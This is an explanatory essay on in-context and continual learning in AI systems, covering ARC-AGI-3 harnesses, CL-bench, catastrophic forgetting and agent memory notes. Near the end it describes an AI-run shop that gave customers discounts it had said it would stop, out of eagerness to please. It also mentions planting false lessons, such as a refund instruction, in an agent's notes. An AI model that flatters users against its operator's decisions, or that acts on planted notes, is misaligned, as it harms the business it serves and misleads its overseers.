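Researchers have known about this ability since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, but they still disagree about what the network does with the examples. One theory is that attention carries out a sort of training inside the window. Imagine fitting a straight line, y = w × n + b, to the three examples by the method developers use on LLMs. You would start with w and b at zero and move both in the direction that reduces the squared error. After one step of size η, the line's prediction for a new number n is

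prediction = η × Σ yᵢ(nᵢ × n + 1)

where the sum runs over the examples. For n = 10 the sum is 3 × 11 + 5 × 21 + 7 × 31 = 355. With η = 0.06 the prediction is 21.3, and enough further steps would bring it to 21. The formula looks a lot like attention, because it adds up the examples' answers after multiplying each by how well its input matches the new one. A layer could thus produce the answer that a step of training would have given, without training anything. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can do exactly this, and that small networks which had practised only on such problems ended up with weights close to the ones required.

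The other theory is that the model weighs up rules it already knows, as Bayes' theorem recommends:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

After 1→3, the rule could be n + 2, 3n or 2n + 1. The second example, 2→5, eliminates n + 2 and 3n, which would have given 4 and 6. But more than one rule will always fit, however many examples there are. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 are also the first three odd primes, so the answer for 10 could be 31, the tenth odd prime. On this theory, the model answers 21 because its training made simple arithmetic rules much likelier than lists of primes. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed the theory in 2021 and supported it with networks trained on artificial text.

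Both theories may be partly right, but there is little evidence that either describes a large model. The clearest results come from small networks and toy problems. In their simplest forms, both theories also imply that the order of the examples makes no difference, but reordering them can noticeably change an LLM's answer. So we don't know the mechanism well enough to use it to settle whether in-context learning is learning. Even if we did, people's views might not line up neatly with the two theories, since a detective who uses the evidence to choose between three suspects she already knew about has still learned who did it.

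### Games without instructions

Continuing a short list of numbers is easy, and the model has surely seen similar lists before. ARC-AGI-3 gives much better evidence of how far in-context learning goes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning.

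The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as flowers, so players need only the kind of basic knowledge that Chollet's original puzzles required. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The designers keep 110 games private and use 55 of those to test commercial models.

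The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

score = (h / a)²

with a small bonus, up to a limit, for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking costs nothing because only moves in the game count as actions. The test therefore measures sample efficiency, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

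### Why humans score both 100% and 48%

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. It invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, had ten of them try each game for the first time, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The 100% therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that the average visitor could.

The baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished. If five out of ten people finish a level, in 40, 50, 60, 80 and 120 actions, the baseline is 60. The two fastest score a little over 100%, the third scores 100%, the fourth 56% and the fifth 25%, while the five who gave up score nothing. The ten people average a little over 40%, although the foundation could truthfully say that humans solved the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3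 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

A forum user called momom2 is right that the human baseline describes successful players. A machine that scored 50% in the spring would have been about as good as a random visitor to the test centre, though most readers of the headline would have thought it half as good. But momom2 is too harsh in calling the comparison of 100% with less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. The foundation published the rule, and its human study was large by the standards of the field. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the human scores for GameWorld, another set of game tests, come from two computer science graduate students.

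OpenAI's estimate is also limited because it appears beside scores on the 25 public games, and people may not average the same on the private ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier, but the testing policy it later published says they are harder than the 55 used for official scores.

Models improved very quickly on this test. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the official leaderboard, 0.50%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% and finished five public games that no model had finished before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter.

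### What each harness lets the model keep

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the summer, although it had finished the computer game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and the short notes that accompanied them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the benchmark's game again at every turn.

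The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold about forty. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which 64 people played the public games while thinking aloud, successful players used about 950 actions per game on average. A model that needed a similar number would have lost the record of most of what it had tried.

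OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. One retained the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize responded by defending its standard setup as the way to compare all companies' models fairly, according to The Decoder.

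By September the foundation was reporting both kinds of result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but the model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. The foundation ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden reasoning the model does.

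| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needs hardly any private reasoning when its memory is intact. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The same article warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because those scores come from different harnesses, though much of the press, including TNW, made that comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

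The oddest figure in the table is the 35.2% for no effort in the Standard harness, which is twice the score for low effort. A plausible explanation is that with no private reasoning, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of its reasoning privately, and the harness discards that part. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize uses a single run.

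Astra kept unusually good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. A model on the Standard harness needs to take good notes as well as work out the rules, because anything it doesn't write down is lost by the next move.

### The model or its memory

Astra had the same weights when it scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so the weights can't explain the difference between those scores. But memory alone doesn't explain the 99.9%, because Sol had the same two features when it scored 38.3%, although that was on the public games. Better weights and better memory each made a large difference, and the adapter result needed both.

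People always play with their memory intact. A visitor to the test centre who worked out on move 12 that the blue block opens the door didn't have to write this down before move 13. Under the Standard harness, the model can keep notes but loses its train of thought after every move, so its position is more like that of Henry Molaison with a notepad. Astra's score of 62.7% under these conditions is remarkable. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, but that is a strange requirement, since few humans could meet it. The Standard harness is useful for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike, but the adapter is a fairer test of whether a system can learn a new game.

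This defence covers only harnesses that help with memory in general, but engineers can also build a strategy for the games into a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when a team at Duke University built a harness around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In the successful case, the engineers had presumably done much of the learning. The foundation also has a program that scores 100% on all the public games just by replaying human moves, so it ignores public results.

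So the near-perfect scores that companies report with their own software are hard to interpret. Strands Agents, which makes tools for building AI agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, presumably on the public games. Agno, a company in the same business, says it used the public games. It reports that Sol scored 96.15% starting from scratch, and that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after receiving Sol's notes. If that result holds up, much of what one model learns in its context window can be passed to another as plain text.

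Some critics also suspect OpenAI of choosing which score to report. Live Science relays a report that the company's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% before it became 99.9%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy cited the change as a sign of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. But 98.6% is the result for maximum effort and 99.9% the result for high effort, so OpenAI may have changed which one it quoted. All six adapter scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so choosing the best made very little difference.

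Astra was efficient in the number of moves it used, but it was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The expense doesn't affect whether Astra learned the games, though it would matter to anyone deciding whether to use it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, opens with the sentence "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." Five months later Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. This isn't moving the goalposts, though enthusiasts could call it that, because learning like a human means more than learning closed puzzles that take most people only a few minutes each. ARC Prize had said in an earlier announcement that "we do not have AGI" as long as the gap between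 people and machines on such tests remained, but that doesn't imply that we have it once the gap closes.

### Learning from documents

At work, people learn more often by reading than by pressing keys to see what happens. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests learning by reading. The researchers, from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 sets of material containing knowledge that should not have been in models' training data. Some experts invented a legal system for a fictional country or a new programming language. Others altered real documents or used very obscure ones. The material goes into the context window along with 1,899 tasks in total, about half of which depend on earlier ones.

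For instance, a model receives the technical documentation of a fictional drone company called SkyNet Logistics. A user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request that the documentation requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It failed the task because it met two of the four requirements.

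The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so almost everything the models got right must have depended on something they had just read.

GPT-5.1's pass rate of 23.7% is low partly because the marking was strict. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any of them counts as wrong. If a model meets each requirement with probability q, independently of the others, it passes such a task with probability q^16.6, so a pass rate of 23.7% corresponds to a q of about 0.92. The true figure may be lower, because a model that misunderstands the material will fail many requirements at once. Even so, GPT-5.1 may have understood much more than its score suggests. In many jobs, though, a single omission like the missing airspace request would matter more than everything the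 model got right.

The models did worst when they had to infer a rule from data, such as records of electrons moving through a magnetic field, solving 11.8% of such tasks on average. They also did worse as the material got longer. In more than half of its failures, GPT-5.1 had ignored something in the text. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, lower than its predecessor, so improving a model's other abilities doesn't automatically improve this one.

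*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) gives evidence that hidden requirements don't explain the models' failures. It traced about 17,500 detailed requirements back to the material and the tasks, and found that 71.6% were stated explicitly and 95.5% could be traced in some way. It also tested twelve methods of helping models use the material, but these brought little improvement over putting all of it in the window. The *CL-bench* scores date from February, and Astra would probably beat them, but they still show that a model can have everything it needs in its window and fail to use it.

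### Learning or only selecting

The simplest argument for counting all this as learning is that we would count it in a person. If a visitor to the test centre didn't know the rules of a game and played it well ten minutes later, she learned it, whatever happened in her brain. Astra did the same without retraining. Dou and colleagues make a similar point about reading. They think solving even a few tasks about an invented legal system shows an early capacity for "instant learning", which they note avoids the cost of retraining and the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

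Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a more practical argument in his reply to Patel. He expects longer context windows and better surrounding systems to give users what they need without developers having to copy the way people learn. A reader commenting on Interconnects added an idea, credited to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that training and using a model are one continuous process. Lambert's argument doesn't depend on that idea or on what we call learning, and it would succeed if users stopped noticing that the model's weights were frozen.

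A long window has an advantage over a notes file here. If it could hold every draft the house-style editor had ever corrected, it would always include examples of her habit of moving the price to the top, so nobody would have to describe the habit. But the model would have to infer it from examples buried in a very long text. *CL-bench* suggests that in February models were bad both at inferring patterns from examples and at using very long texts. For Lambert to be right, models must get better at using long contexts, in addition to having longer ones.

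Critics point out that learning within the context window is limited in length and disappears when the session ends, unless someone writes it down. Neither limit shows that it isn't learning, since a student who crams for an exam and forgets everything by the next month still learned the material.

A deeper objection is that the examples only select an ability that training had already put in the weights. Some evidence from older models supports this. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models, including GPT-3, examples with random answers in place of the right ones, and the models did almost as well on many tasks. The models had apparently used the examples to identify the kind of task, and for little else. But the next year Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models would follow examples whose answers had been reversed, for instance by calling positive film reviews negative, so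 those models were also learning something from the answers.

In the spring, the foundation made its own version of the objection in *ARC-AGI-3*. It argued that models reason well only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where training provided exact feedback, and so "remain bound to task-specific training", whereas people's ability to reason doesn't depend on knowing the field. That was a reasonable conclusion when the best model scored 0.50%, but it is much harder to defend now that Astra has played unfamiliar games more efficiently than most of the people who finished them.

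A supporter could still ask how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation believes that developers' training had already covered its two earlier tests, perhaps by accident. Gemini 3 once used the correct code numbers for the colours in those puzzles although nobody had told it the code. If a company trained a model on a million homemade puzzle games, the private ones might contain little that was new to it. The published results contain no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't inspect the training data.

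The objection is wrong about facts, because a model can't select the laws of a fictional country from its weights, and the score of under 1% without the material confirms this. It may well be right about methods. Dou and colleagues say that in their test the knowledge is new while the reasoning comes from the model, and Astra presumably already knew how to try one key at a time and keep a list of coordinates. But people also bring old methods to new tasks. Someone who takes up bridge already knows how to count cards and guess what an opponent is holding, and we still say that she is learning the game.

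The difference between a person learning a card game and a model learning it in context may appear later, when the person has played for a year. By then she no longer consults the rules, she sees at a glance which hands are promising, and she builds further skills on that one. Practice has changed how she thinks about the game. A model with fixed weights can add to the text it reads, but it has to process that text with the same network as on the first day. If some skills can't be put into text that the network already knows how to use, the model won't be able to learn them in context, however long the window is. Nobody has shown that such skills exist, though the difficulty of learning to ride a bicycle from a book suggests that they might.

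Researchers could test this by inventing a game as deep as bridge, with no close relative in the training data, and letting a model play thousands of hands with its whole history in the context window. If the model stopped improving after the first few dozen hands while human beginners kept improving for months, the critics would have good evidence that it was only selecting and combining what it already had. If it kept improving until it could beat people who had played for a year, its improvement would be very hard to describe as selection.

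An easier test would use two copies of the house-style assistant. One would have all of the editor's drafts and corrections in its context window. The other would have an empty window, but a developer would have retrained its weights on the same material. Both would then write a kind of document she had never edited, and she would judge the results without knowing which copy wrote which. If she couldn't tell them apart, Brockman would be right that where the memory sits is a detail. If she kept preferring the retrained copy's work, retraining would have taught it something from her corrections that the other copy couldn't learn by reading them.

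## Can AI systems learn lastingly from experience?

Training on the editor's drafts could damage something the retrained copy of the house-style assistant had already learned. The other copy doesn't run this risk. A model with only two weights is enough to show how the damage happens.

### How new training damages an old skill

Suppose the model computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model's first task is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1). Weights of (1, 1) do this, since 1 + 1 = 2. Its second task is to answer 0 when the input is (1, 0). It answers 1, so a developer trains it on that example alone. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The second input is 0, so w₂ doesn't change, while w₁ falls from 1 to 0. The model now gets the second task right, but with weights of (0, 1), its answer to the first task has dropped from 2 to 1. The training didn't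 penalize this error because it didn't include the first example.

The model could have solved both tasks, since weights of (0, 2) give 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. But training moved the weights to the nearest values that solved the new task, and those values no longer solved the old one. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen even when a network has spare capacity.

Each weight in an LLM contributes to many skills, so further training can damage much more. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from August, cites a study in which further training eroded the specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension of models with one to seven billion weights. The larger models forgot more. Another study in the survey found that part of the loss was recoverable, because the models still had the knowledge but had stopped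 applying it properly. The developer may therefore be able to repair the model cheaply, but in the meantime a customer may still get a worse answer in German.

### Rehearsing old data and protecting old weights

The most obvious remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the two-weight model, suppose each step corrects one error completely with the smallest possible change to the weights. At (0, 1), the model's answer to the first example is 1 too low, so the step adds 0.5 to both weights and gives (0.5, 1.5). The step for the second example then returns w₁ to 0, giving (0, 1.5). The next round ends at (0, 1.75) and the one after at (0, 1.875). Each round halves the distance to (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

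Replaying old training data works in large models too, but the developer has to keep that data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that modern LLMs go through many rounds of training, each of which would need its own replay.

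Developers may need to reuse only a small share of a model's old training data when they teach it something new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* claims that they have to retrain the model on everything it already knew plus the new material, but a reader called this an exaggeration and seems to be right. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which a small share of old data was enough to keep forgetting close to negligible in models of up to ten billion weights. That helps a company that updates its model a few times a year, but it helps less with the editor's lessons, because the firm would have to keep her drafts, with the clients' names in them, for as long as it wanted the assistant to remember her style.

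Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed a method that needs no old data once the old task is finished. They call it elastic weight consolidation. It estimates how much the old task depends on each weight, and then penalises changes to the important ones while the model learns the new task:

L(w) = L_new(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after the old task, Fᵢ is that weight's importance, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the springs are stiffer on more important weights.

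The method can't fully solve the two-weight problem. Both weights matter equally to the first task, so let both values of F be 1, and let the error on the new task be w₁²/2. The total is then lowest at w₁ = λ/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 1. With λ = 1, the weights end up at (0.5, 1), and the model outputs 1.5 instead of 2 on the first task and 0.5 instead of 0 on the second. A higher λ improves the first output and worsens the second, but together they are always off by a total of 1. The weights (0, 2) would solve both tasks, but w₂ would have to rise to get there, and the penalty holds it at 1.

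The first task needed only the sum of the two weights to stay at 2, not each weight to stay at 1, so a penalty on changes to the sum would have led straight to (0, 2). But recording how every pair of weights can trade off would take about half a billion billion numbers for a network with a billion weights, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat each weight separately.

They argue that this matters less in a large network, where so many combinations of weights do the same job that one of them probably lies near the old weights. Their results partly support this. They had a program learn ten Atari games in turn and scored each game up to one point, which the program earned by playing at human level or better. With ordinary training its total stayed below 1, because it forgot each game while learning the next. With the penalty it learned several games and kept them. The program also had a few weights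 reserved for each game and a short-term store of past play for each, so its success wasn't due to the penalty alone. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the simpler experiments, on images of handwritten digits, and found much less forgetting but slightly slower learning of new tasks. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the original paper, and almost nine years later he still named memory as a key capability that AI lacked.

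### Adding weights and changing them during use

Another approach keeps the old weights fixed and adds new ones. In the two-weight model, a developer could freeze (1, 1) and add a third weight of −1 that takes effect only on the second task, which would make both answers right. But the system would then have to identify which task it has been given, because real users don't label their requests.

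The most popular version for LLMs is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains small sets of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and doubts that any number of sticky notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. LoRA can also cause forgetting, because the extra weights normally affect every answer the model gives, including answers unrelated to the new lesson.

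Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to make the changes more selective. They replaced one layer in the middle of a model with a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a small number for each word. To teach it a fact, they picked out the slots that the new text used heavily and ordinary text seldom used:

score of a slot = (its share of all reads for the new text) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

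B is the number of batches of ordinary text they used for comparison, 1,000 in the main experiments, and b is the number of those batches in which the model read the slot. Training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. A slot read in every batch scores zero, since log 1 = 0, so it stays fixed however useful it is for the new fact.

The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on separate general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the selective method, which taught it at least as many of the new facts.

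Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) later got less encouraging results in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, using a smaller model and questions from medical exams. With the selective method, the model forgot very little, but its exam score rose by only 2.5 percentage points, less than with either of the other methods. The researchers added the memory slots to a finished model, whereas the model in the Meta experiment had been trained with them from the start, which may explain some of the difference. Both experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use at work, and both mostly tested whether the model remembered facts, which is quite different from learning how a particular editor likes a proposal to begin.

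The weights can also change while the model is in use. In test-time training, part of the network keeps adjusting as it reads, storing a compressed version of the text. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that changes when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning design has layers that change at different speeds. If the developer discards the changes when the session ends, the model loses what it learned, much as it would from a context window, but keeping them lets them accumulate over months, and forgetting becomes a danger again.

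Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it faced, and people still do both for the model. Some methods try to train a model without people supplying the correct answers. In one that Hou and colleagues describe, a model answers the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains itself to give that answer. This can work when the model is usually right, but if most of its answers share a mistake, it will presumably learn the mistake more thoroughly.

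More promisingly, the survey also reports that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts than when they copy examples from elsewhere. A new task can have many solutions, and training on a model's own attempts tends to find one that changes its existing behaviour very little. A working assistant would produce this kind of data, because its experience, like an employee's, would consist largely of its own attempts.

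### Lessons kept as notes

Notes avoid catastrophic forgetting because the weights never change. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a month on the job. The three researchers work for The Memory Company and were testing its memory system, Spark, so they had an interest in the result.

The agent worked for an imaginary bank. In each of 97 tasks, a customer played by another LLM made a request, and the agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes in the bank's records. The agent did all 97 tasks in each of four rounds. After each conversation it could write a lesson, such as what to do when a customer mentions a certain circumstance. In one version it learned only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. This table gives the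 average success rate over the four rounds.

| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Shown corrections | Reading the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 successes in the first round to 48 in the fourth, while without memory it started at 22 and stayed roughly level. So a system with frozen weights can improve with experience, even when the model is already fairly good.

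The agent saw the same tasks four times, though, so it may only have been storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that every conversation went differently, and that each model did better with the other's notes than with none, which suggests the notes contained usable rules. The reply is fair, but the agent's first attempts at the tasks went no better than they did without memory, even though by the end of the first round it could search lessons from nearly all the other tasks. Tablan and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks had little in common. But a new bank clerk would normally handle her ninety-seventh customer better than her first, even if no two wanted the same thing, and the experiment found no sign of that kind of progress.

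*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) tested whether agents could learn from experience with simulated apps for tasks such as email, shopping and payments. The agents wrote lessons from one set of tasks and then attempted 168 others. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the new tasks without its lessons and 89.3% with all 191 of them. Three quarters of the lessons each came from a single episode. When an LLM condensed the lessons into twelve well-written rules, the gain shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 2.9. Patel had made a similar complaint about Claude Code's summaries.

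More lessons didn't always improve a model's score. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its lessons. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, but to about 55% with only the 29 or so that seemed most relevant.

The notes can also be wrong. From several episodes, the agent had learned to keep requesting pages of results until one had fewer items than the limit. It assumed that the limit was 20, but the app returned only 5 items per page, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. A person had to rewrite the lesson. The system had ranked it highly because it came up often, and had no way to detect that it caused failures. Jayaram and colleagues say they wouldn't let such a system run unattended without some signal of whether its lessons are correct.

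Even a correct note may not change what an agent does. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the right fact available and failed to act on it about half the time. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared fifteen memory methods and found that none worked consistently, and that putting the full history into a long context window often worked about as well. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), some methods did worse than having no memory at all, apparently because the system retrieved memories that resembled the current task but didn't help with it.

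Hou and colleagues conclude that notes, skill files and similar methods only partly substitute for continual learning. One reason they give is that people usually revise them. That is true of a rule file that a programmer edits by hand, but much less true of the agents at IBM and The Memory Company, which wrote their own lessons. They also say that notes are tied to one setting and transfer badly, though the two models that benefited from each other's notes are some evidence against this. Their strongest point is that methods that run without people are still immature, and the pagination rule is a good example.

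### What products do, and why developers freeze the weights

Products at the end of 2026 rely mostly on notes. Chatbots such as Claude save facts about a user in a separate database and look them up in later conversations. Programming tools read files of standing instructions that developers revise during a project. IBM has put its lesson-writing system into two of its products. Anthropic offers a process it calls "dreaming" for agents that it hosts. The process removes stale entries from an agent's memory and settles contradictions in favour of the latest entry. This keeps facts such as a client's address current, but it can also let a mistaken new entry replace a correct old one.

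Retraining on what users do is less common, and it rarely teaches a model about one particular user. Google lets business customers train LoRA additions for its Gemini models. Companies also train later models on some of their users' conversations. The company behind the programming tool Cursor said in September 2025 that it was retraining the model that suggests edits on whether programmers accepted them, and releasing new versions throughout the day. This is lasting learning from experience in the full sense, but for a narrow skill with immediate feedback on every attempt. It also improves the suggestions for programmers on average, which may not suit any particular programmer.

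Developers have good reasons to keep the weights of their main models frozen, the first of which is testing. A company checks a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and those checks apply to the weights it tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. A company that retrained its model every night would have to repeat the tests each time or sell an untested model.

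Privacy is another reason. As with the house-style assistant, weights that several firms share could reveal one firm's client names to another. Separate weights for each firm would prevent this, but then the firms couldn't benefit from one another's experience.

Users may also teach the model bad things on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Many of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat after them, which requires no learning, and it isn't publicly known how far users' messages changed the underlying program. So Tay shows that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a chatbot's weights keep changing.

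None of these protections covers the notes. An assistant with a year of notes can behave quite differently from the one its developer tested, and a malicious customer can try to plant a false lesson. The agent may also confidently record its own mistakes, which is why Tablan and colleagues let theirs save lessons only after a conversation had ended. The advantage of notes is that a manager can read them and delete a bad one, such as an instruction somebody planted to give everyone a refund.

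### Weeks on the job

A few companies have put AI in charge of small businesses to find out how an agent copes when one bad decision affects the next month, which experiments with banking tasks can't show. Wiblin (2026), in a July episode about forecasts of AGI, discusses simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real shop and café whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure the gap between tidy tasks and messy work, and considers the nature of that gap one of the biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive.

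In the best-known trial, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claude could search the web, email suppliers, set prices and keep notes. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, Claude agreed and announced that it would stop the discounts, but it resumed them within days.

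This looks like a failure to learn, and Anthropic described it as one, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The model may have had the decision in its notes and ignored it, as the agents in *When Does Memory Help?* often did. Or it may have been too eager to please, as Anthropic suspected, because developers train these models to be helpful to whoever is asking. In that case, a better memory alone would not have solved the problem.

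Andon Labs' simulated vending machine provides some evidence for explanations other than memory. In the first study, published in February 2025, every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then went badly off course. These failures didn't tend to happen when the context window filled up and the model began to lose old information, so the researchers concluded that running out of memory wasn't the cause.

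The real shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, and by then it mostly made money. But Anthropic had switched to newer models, added better tools for tracking customers and stock, and made the agent follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People had done most of the learning that improved the business. It would be more informative to leave the same model and tools in place for six months and see whether the losses shrank.

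These trials used models that are now old. Current ones would probably run a better shop, but that may not show whether they learn, because a model that already knows not to sell below cost has less need to find it out. Jayaram and colleagues read hundreds of records of agents at work and say that failures rarely came from missing knowledge. The agents knew how the app worked but kept making the same kinds of mistakes. Experience ought to correct repeated mistakes, so on this evidence the lack of learning doesn't cause most of the failures but does allow them to continue.

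### How the forecasts stand

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which quotes both, reports that their remarks made people wonder whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't.

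Amodei gave no date and no standard, so his claim is hard to refute. The results with notes give it some support, because a fairly simple method produced real gains. The research on changing weights gives it less, since the best published results still come from small models.

The deadline for Douglas's forecast is close, and as of November no published research looks like a satisfying solution. Hou and colleagues wrote in August that how a system should decide whether to put a lesson in its weights, keep it as a note or throw it away was still an open problem, and the IBM group won't yet leave its own system unattended. A company may have a better method that it hasn't announced. Someone satisfied with a good notes file could also say that Douglas was right, but notes files already existed when he made the forecast, so it is hard to see what he would have been predicting.

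Patel had expected slower progress. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He noted that AI companies pay for huge numbers of training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models were about to learn on the job, he thought, these exercises would be pointless, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

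Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but pointed out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist does a hundred such tasks a day. He argued that nobody will build a training program for each task, and that the biologist is valuable because she can learn them without one.

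The story is persuasive about the biologist's job, but the argument from spending is weaker. A company might pay for Excel exercises to win customers this year, even if it expects the exercises to be obsolete in three years. Enough different exercises may also teach a model how to learn. If so, models trained on more of them should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are at least consistent with this.

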